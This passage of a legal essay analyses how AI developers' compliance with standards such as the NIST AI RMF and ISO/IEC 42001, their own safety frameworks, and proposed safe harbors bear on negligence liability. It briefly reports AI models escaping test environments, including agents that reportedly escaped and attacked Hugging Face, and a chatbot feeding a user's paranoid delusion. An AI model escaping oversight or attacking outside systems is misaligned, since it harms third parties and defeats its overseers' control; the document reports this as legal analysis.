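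The developer's best response is to dispute the plaintiff's estimate of the monitor's benefit. The monitor is worth its price only if it reduces the yearly chance of harm by more than 0.4 percentage points, and nobody can measure the probability of such a rare event very precisely. If competitors evaluated similar systems and decided they wouldn't work, that is a good reason to doubt the plaintiff's figure, but their failure to buy one proves very little if they never considered it.

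A plaintiff who wins this argument could still lose the case, because a plaintiff normally has to show that the missing precaution would more likely than not have prevented the injury. On these numbers, the monitor would have prevented only half of such harms, which falls just short of that standard. The plaintiff would need more specific evidence, such as logs showing that the model did exactly what the monitor is designed to detect.

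Suppose the developer had followed the NIST AI RMF. Its lawyers could show jurors dated records of who was responsible for the risk, what harms the company had identified, how it tested for them and why it decided against the monitor. An expert could testify that competent developers work this way. The records would strongly rebut a claim that the company never thought about the danger.

The plaintiff would want the same records. If the developer estimated a 2 percent chance of a $500 million harm, the records show that it foresaw the harm and give the plaintiff a starting point for the calculation. If the records don't mention the harm, the plaintiff can argue that the company's process missed an obvious risk. Hurwitz and Lu imagine a companion app for young people whose maker has a governance process but never considered how conversations might escalate toward self-harm. Following the framework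 would not show that the remaining risk was acceptable in either case, because NIST leaves each company to set its own risk tolerance.

### A developer's own safety framework

Several AI developers also publish safety frameworks that describe the tests they will run and the safeguards they will add as their models become more capable. In *Incentives or Obligations?* (2026), published by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, Fryc notes that a California law now requires developers to disclose whether and how far they incorporate national, international and industry standards. A watchdog has already accused OpenAI of violating that law, which OpenAI disputes (Fortune, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim*, 2026).

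A plaintiff can cite a defendant's published framework as a standard the defendant chose for itself. Hurwitz and Lu cite *Commonwealth v. Angelo Todesca Corp.* (2006), a criminal prosecution in Massachusetts. The company's safety policy required its trucks to have working backup alarms. A truck without one reversed into a police officer and killed him, and the state's highest court held that jurors could treat the breach of company policy as evidence of negligence. An AI developer that promised to test every new model for hacking ability but released one untested would face a similar argument if the omission made an attack more likely.

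A framework can also support a claim that the company misled people. In *Herrera v. Sherrill* (2023), a federal court allowed expert testimony that a company had promoted its compliance with a standard without testing for it. Because such a claim is about whether the company told the truth, whether competitors were equally careless matters much less.

But publishing a framework does not automatically create a legal duty to follow it. When a plaintiff argues that a company took on a duty voluntarily, courts typically require proof that someone relied on the commitment or that the company's failure increased the risk. In 2017, in litigation over Syngenta's genetically modified corn, a federal court in Kansas rejected the argument that the company had assumed a duty by undertaking to follow an industry policy. The plaintiffs' losses were purely economic. The limit matters most in such cases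 because developers already owe a general duty of reasonable care not to injure people or damage property, as Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey point out. Someone who was physically injured would therefore usually need the framework only to help prove breach.

All this gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep its framework vague. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan argues more broadly that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, even though society depends on them to find those risks. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for suing AI developers but concludes that it can't solve this problem, and that regulators or credibly neutral experts need the power to make sure developers investigate properly.

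### What has happened in AI cases so far

Fryc claims that courts already rely on the NIST AI RMF and similar frameworks when they decide what reasonable care requires. The article does not support this. In discussing litigation, Fryc mostly says that courts *can* use such frameworks. The two cases the article quotes support the ordinary rule that jurors may hear about voluntary guidelines, but neither involved AI, and both were decided more than a decade before NIST published its framework. *Elledge v. Richland/Lexington School District Five* (2000) was about a playground injury, and the defendant in *Cook v. Royal Caribbean Cruises* (2012) was a cruise line. Hurwitz and Lu, also writing in 2026, say that courts have adopted few AI standards. Fryc also suggests that following NIST or ISO standards can be "dispositive" in most strict-liability cases about AI, which is hard to reconcile with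 Hurwitz and Lu's survey or with the law in states that keep such evidence from the jury altogether.

The clearest example of a jury hearing about a standard for automated systems is *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019, a driver using Tesla's Autopilot bent down to pick up a phone, and the car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. Tesla wanted to tell the jurors about SAE J3016, an industry standard that sorts driving automation into levels. Autopilot was Level 2, which means the driver must supervise it at all times. The plaintiffs tried to exclude the standard, but the judge saw no unfair prejudice and let Tesla use it.

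In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33 percent at fault and awarded about $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages. The verdict doesn't show how the jurors weighed J3016. They assigned most of the fault elsewhere, so they may well have accepted that the driver should have been watching the road. But the standard only classifies systems by what they do and what they leave to the driver. It doesn't address whether Tesla did enough to keep drivers attentive, or whether its marketing encouraged them to trust the car too much. The case was still on appeal in July 2026. That month, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技. They argued mainly about the size of those damages, not the standard.

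*Garcia v. Character Technologies* could have led to a ruling on what a careful chatbot company does. Megan Garcia sued after her teenage son, who had formed an attachment to a companion chatbot, died by suicide. In May 2025, the trial judge declined to dismiss the main claims on free-speech grounds. The parties then reached a settlement, reported in January 2026, with undisclosed terms. Hurwitz and Lu expect other early cases to settle too. Companies would then change their practices to avoid lawsuits, without any court having ruled on which practices were adequate.

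California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over a different kind of harm. That July, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI had tested the models in a flawed way and without proper oversight (Wells, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, 2026). It also accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026).

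In the remarks Wells quotes, Attorney General Rob Bonta faults OpenAI for inadequate monitoring and controls but does not compare it with other developers. If OpenAI answers that its competitors test their models the same way, that would be relevant to whether its precautions were reasonable, but custom is weakest as evidence when the danger falls on outsiders. Evidence of custom would not rebut the charge of deception. OpenAI has said that it improved safety after the summer, and the state may try to use those improvements to show that better controls were feasible earlier.

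Ramakrishnan proposes changing negligence law so that when a model does something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional tort, the plaintiff could get to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. The developer could still tell the jurors that it had followed the usual standards, but it could no longer end the case early by pointing out that the plaintiff had no other proof of breach.

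### Could outside audits become custom?

Outside audits could become a customary precaution among AI developers. A handful of companies dominate frontier AI development, as Ramakrishnan notes, so a practice needs only a few adopters to become common there. If those companies all hired outside auditors, even voluntarily, a competitor that hadn't would have to explain why.

Whether a practice counts as custom would depend largely on what the companies actually did, since a promise to hire an auditor is not yet a custom of using one. The practice would also have to be reasonably well defined. If one company's auditor tests models for dangerous behavior and another's only reviews paperwork, a plaintiff can't say much about what the industry customarily does.

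Widespread auditing would be better evidence that audits are affordable than that they work. A plaintiff would still have to prove causation, and that will be difficult until auditors have a record of catching dangerous faults.

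## Should compliance with AI standards count for more than evidence?

Following a recognized AI standard currently gives a developer some useful evidence of reasonable care but doesn't guarantee that it will avoid liability. Some scholars would keep this rule. Others would let AI engineers' own customs define reasonable care, as doctors' customs do in malpractice cases, or have legislatures protect developers that pass an inspection. Still others would hold developers liable for some harms however careful they were, so compliance would not be a defense to those claims.

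### Keeping the ordinary rule

Ramakrishnan defends negligence mainly because it is flexible. It covers a model that thieves took from a poorly guarded server or one that escaped during an internal test, while products liability would miss both because it covers only products that a company sells or distributes. Negligence also lets a court consider how a model benefits other people. For example, a model that finds software flaws helps attackers, but it may help the people who repair those flaws even more.

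This flexibility is hardest on the injured person, who has to prove what a company did wrong and may have trouble finding expert witnesses. Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of the leading developers founded and now staff many of the outside groups that test models, that some of these people probably still own shares in the developers, and that the groups need the developers' permission to do their work.

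The remedy is Ramakrishnan's proposed "behavioral malfunction doctrine", which would let a case reach the jury based on the model's behavior alone. Suppose a chatbot assures a psychotic user that his mother is plotting to kill him, and he kills her. Her family would need to prove what the chatbot did and that it caused her death, but not how the developer had been careless. Negligence law already has a similar doctrine, res ipsa loquitur ("the thing speaks for itself"), for accidents that ordinarily happen only when someone has been careless. A court could count a model's behavior as a malfunction if it resembled a crime or an intentional tort, or if it violated people's clear expectations of safety or the developer's own intentions.

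Evidence of compliance would still matter. In the milder version of the proposal, jurors may infer carelessness from the malfunction but don't have to, and the developer can use its testing records to argue against that inference. In the stronger version, the developer has to prove that it took reasonable care, so those records become the core of its defense.

The lawsuit over the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had used ChatGPT, shows what the argument might look like. OpenAI responded that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly and that the model had passed. The complaint alleges that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, which, if true, makes the passing score much weaker evidence of reasonable care.

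Keeping the ordinary rule does not address Ramakrishnan's other concern, that liability discourages developers from investigating risks. A company's own study of a danger may help a plaintiff prove causation, or win punitive damages by showing that the company knew of the danger. Drug and car makers have the same incentive not to investigate, but regulators can require them to test their products.

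Ramakrishnan suggests several ways legislatures could respond. One is to impose extra damages on a developer that injures someone after failing to hire competent, independent investigators. Another would apply after a catastrophe if the developer had omitted a concrete precaution that at least one comparable company used, and that precaution could plausibly have prevented the catastrophe. This would go well beyond *The T.J. Hooper*, because one company's precaution could outweigh the practice of the rest of the industry. Ramakrishnan doubts that even these measures would remove the need for outside oversight.

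### Treating AI developers like doctors

In medicine, the profession's custom largely defines reasonable care, and jurors cannot find the custom itself unreasonable. Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, argues that this professional standard of care makes sense when uncertain science requires practitioners to use judgment, bad results are unavoidable even for competent people, and society can't do without the service. Without some deference to custom, jurors would be too quick to blame doctors when patients died.

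Choi's proposal for AI has two stages. For now, Choi would impose strict liability because AI is not yet essential. Under strict liability, a plaintiff doesn't have to prove carelessness. Choi compares AI to early aviation, which the first *Restatement* classed as ultrahazardous in 1938, partly because flying was not yet a common or essential way to travel.

Once AI becomes an ordinary part of life, Choi would apply the malpractice standard to aspects on which experts can't agree and have to use their discretion, and ordinary reasonable care to areas where they can agree on baseline standards.

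Choi doesn't assign every task to a category, but the article's account of how engineers build models suggests how some might be classified. Choosing a learning algorithm and its settings still involves a lot of trial and error, so it is a good candidate for the malpractice standard. Labeling and cleaning data is more routine, and standard labels and certified datasets could remove much of the guesswork, so ordinary care seems to fit better. Testing might also shift toward ordinary care as measurements improve.

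The first stage already looks dated. Ramakrishnan describes models working as programmers, research assistants and customer-service agents. These uses make the comparison with aviation in the 1930s harder to sustain than it was in 2024, though they don't make models as essential as hospitals.

The obvious objection to the second stage is that AI developers, unlike doctors, are not a licensed profession. Choi says this misunderstands the doctrine's history, because courts began deferring to doctors when medicine had little prestige and its practitioners were fighting among themselves. That is a fair account of the rule's origin but a less convincing reason to extend the rule today, since a licensing board can at least stop a dangerous doctor from practicing.

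Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, proposes turning AI engineering into a profession. Engineers would need licenses to build commercial AI products, would develop technical standards for particular fields, and would police one another, with malpractice suits available when that policing failed. Sharma hopes this would move control over safety decisions from companies to their engineers. But the proposal gives courts little reason to defer to the industry before these institutions exist.

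Courts also have little AI industry custom to defer to. Rebecca Crootof, who reviewed Choi's article for Jotwell in 2024, noted that OpenAI had identified many of the ways ChatGPT could cause harm. A jury applying ordinary negligence could decide that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate, but under a professional standard the company could reply that it was already doing more than custom required. Malpractice law also accepts practices that only a respectable minority follows, so a developer could more easily find a custom that supports its conduct. This seems a strong reason to keep the ordinary rule for a young industry whose firms are competing to release products quickly.

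### Protecting developers that pass an inspection

Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification of AI systems, objects to leaving these questions to juries at all. Jurors aren't experts, and they may have to decide whether a company chose sensible tests ten years earlier, when the field was new. By then, Fathom argues, other companies would learn very little from the verdict about what to do next. It wants experts to keep the standards current and companies to have a clear and affordable way to meet them.

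Ball (2025), then a fellow at Fathom, turns a similar idea into a statutory safe harbor in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A safe harbor protects a firm from liability if it meets stated conditions. The government would authorize private bodies to certify AI developers, and these bodies could compete with different standards and methods. Developers that chose to join and met what Ball calls a heightened standard of care could not be sued in tort when customers misused their models. The plan covers software but not self-driving cars or robots.

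The private bodies would both write the standards and check compliance with them. According to *Liability for Misuse of Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, each body would audit its developers once a year and could withdraw their protection. The government would periodically audit and relicense the bodies, and could bar any that negligently ignored violations. A developer would lose its protection for reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct. *Putting Private Governance into Action*, a post in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes much the same terms but broader protection, from *all* tort liability in the state.

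The best argument for this plan is that a promise of legal certainty might persuade most developers to accept yearly inspections, which nobody can currently force on them. A company that disliked the standards could stay out and take its chances in court.

But the exceptions leave out ordinary negligence, which most plaintiffs would be trying to prove. Suppose a certified developer carelessly leaves a weakness in its safeguards that the standard didn't cover, and a thief uses the model to empty a stranger's bank account. The victim could sue the thief, who has probably disappeared, but not the developer. The basic objection, which a reader of Hyperdimensional raised against another of Ball's plans, is that companies can already offer compliance as evidence of care, so making it a safe harbor moves the law in the industry's favor.

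Who picks the inspector also matters. If developers can choose among competing inspectors, a lenient one will attract customers. Ball anticipates this "race to the bottom" and relies on the government to stop it, but officials would need enough expertise to notice that a standard was too weak, and they would be short of independent experts for the same reason plaintiffs are.

A rebuttable presumption would be a more modest reward. Certification would count as reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise, for instance by showing that the standard ignored the danger that caused the injury. Fathom doesn't commit to either, but its wish to let plaintiffs have "their day in court" fits a presumption better than an immunity.

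Ball's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* discusses other arrangements, which would protect companies that accept a central regulator or that meet best practices set by the companies themselves or by a standards body. Ball's draft *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, written for Congress, has no safe harbor. It would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and would direct courts to consider how a developer distributed its model and who controlled it. The section on lawsuits expressly creates no defense or presumption and does not change the burden of proof.

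### Making care irrelevant

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil would treat some frontier AI development like blasting with dynamite or keeping tigers. People who do these things must pay for the injuries they cause even if they took every reasonable precaution, because the activities are uncommon and remain dangerous when done carefully. A developer could not defeat such a claim by proving that it followed NIST, ISO or other standards, although its conduct might still affect punitive damages.

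In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that liability directly addresses the central policy problem, the risks developers create for other people. According to Ramakrishnan, a later paper by Weil argues that negligence can't do this properly because it depends on identifying a precaution the developer failed to take. If a model does something dangerous that nobody knew how to predict or prevent, there may be no such precaution.

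Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can be careless in itself. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also looked for AI developers that had defended a suit over a model's dangerous behavior by arguing that nobody could have predicted or prevented it, and found none. The companies said they had taken reasonable precautions. So the gap may be smaller than Weil suggests, though juries would still have to judge releases whose risks even the experts didn't understand.

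A second reply concerns disasters too large for the developer to pay for. Suppose a company worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1 percent risk of disaster, but the damage would be $1 trillion with the safer release and $5 trillion with the more profitable one. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, a jury might decide that the company was careful because it chose the safer release, which would save it from bankruptcy. Its lawyers could also tell management that following best practices offers some protection.

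This is a good reason to let compliance count for something, but only for enormous losses. When the developer can afford to pay for the harm, strict liability gives it every reason to avoid the accident, and the victim doesn't have to argue over standards. The choice then depends more on whether the cost of liability would discourage companies from releasing models that mostly help people.

### What the statutes protect against

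The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, contains a defense based on NIST's work, but the defense does not apply to private tort suits. It appears in § 552.105, which covers the attorney general's claims for penalties and injunctions. The act forbids certain intentional uses of AI, such as developing a system to encourage self-harm or crime. Under § 552.101, only the attorney general can enforce the act, apart from some sanctions by state licensing agencies, and individuals have no right to sue under it.

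Even in Texas, substantially complying with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognized framework does not protect a company unless it also discovered its own violation through an internal review. The same section presumes only that a company used the reasonable care the act requires, so the ordinary rule still governs a negligence suit against a developer in Texas.

Colorado's 2024 act on AI discrimination had a similar defense for companies that found and fixed a violation and otherwise complied with the NIST AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent framework. It too applied only to enforcement by the attorney general. Legislators postponed the act to June 2026, then replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions before it took effect, so no company could use the defense.

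A legislature can state explicitly how compliance affects private suits. Ohio did this for data breaches in 2018. A company whose security program reasonably conforms to a listed framework, such as NIST's on cybersecurity, has a defense to tort claims that poor security led to a breach. In Congress, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would protect AI developers from civil suits when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their products to serve clients. The developer would have to publish technical information about its model and explain its known failures, and would lose the protection if it acted recklessly. The bill has not become law. It would reward disclosure, which is easier to check than safety but doesn't guarantee safety.

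State legislators continued to introduce AI bills in 2026, including SB 3502 and SB 3590 in Illinois, HB 712 in Maryland and H 792 in Vermont. For any bill that would give credit for compliance, the first question is whether it covers suits by injured people or, like the Texas act, only suits by the state.

Under Article 40 of the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system or general-purpose model that meets European standards listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply with the parts of the act that those standards cover. The presumption helps a company deal with regulators, but it does not establish that the company took reasonable care toward someone its system injured. ISO/IEC 42001's worldwide use does not qualify it for the presumption.

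### Would today's standards deserve more weight?

Geistfeld and the products *Restatement* would let compliance settle a case only if the rule was current, addressed the specific danger, aimed at more than a minimum, and came from a thorough process. The two best-known AI standards meet few of these conditions:

| Condition | NIST AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thorough process | Mostly met: NIST held workshops and took public comments on drafts | Partly met: experts from many countries agreed on the text, but the public had less of a role |
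| Specific danger addressed | Not met: it tells firms to look for risks | Not met: it covers the firm's management system |
| More than a minimum level of safety | Not met: each firm sets its own risk tolerance | Not met: each firm chooses and justifies its controls |
| Still current | Doubtful: the main text dates from January 2023 | Doubtful: it dates from December 2023 |

The second and third failures matter most, and more frequent updates wouldn't fix them. Neither standard rejects any particular precaution as too expensive, so a jury that required one would not contradict either standard. Choi adds that NIST left evaluations of the framework's effectiveness for "future NIST activities".

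A presumption of due care would be reasonable if it were limited to one danger, such as models helping with cyberattacks, and if an expert body specified how to test for that danger, set a passing score, explained why it had rejected stricter tests and revised the standard every few months. Certifying a company's general governance would not justify protecting it from every tort claim.

The American Law Institute may eventually offer courts and legislatures some guidance. In 2024 it began a project called *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, and Geistfeld, as its reporter, is in charge of drafting. Unlike Restatements, Principles largely recommend what the law should become, which suits a subject with so few decided cases. The project is still at the drafting stage, and both the institute's Council and its members must approve a text before it becomes official.
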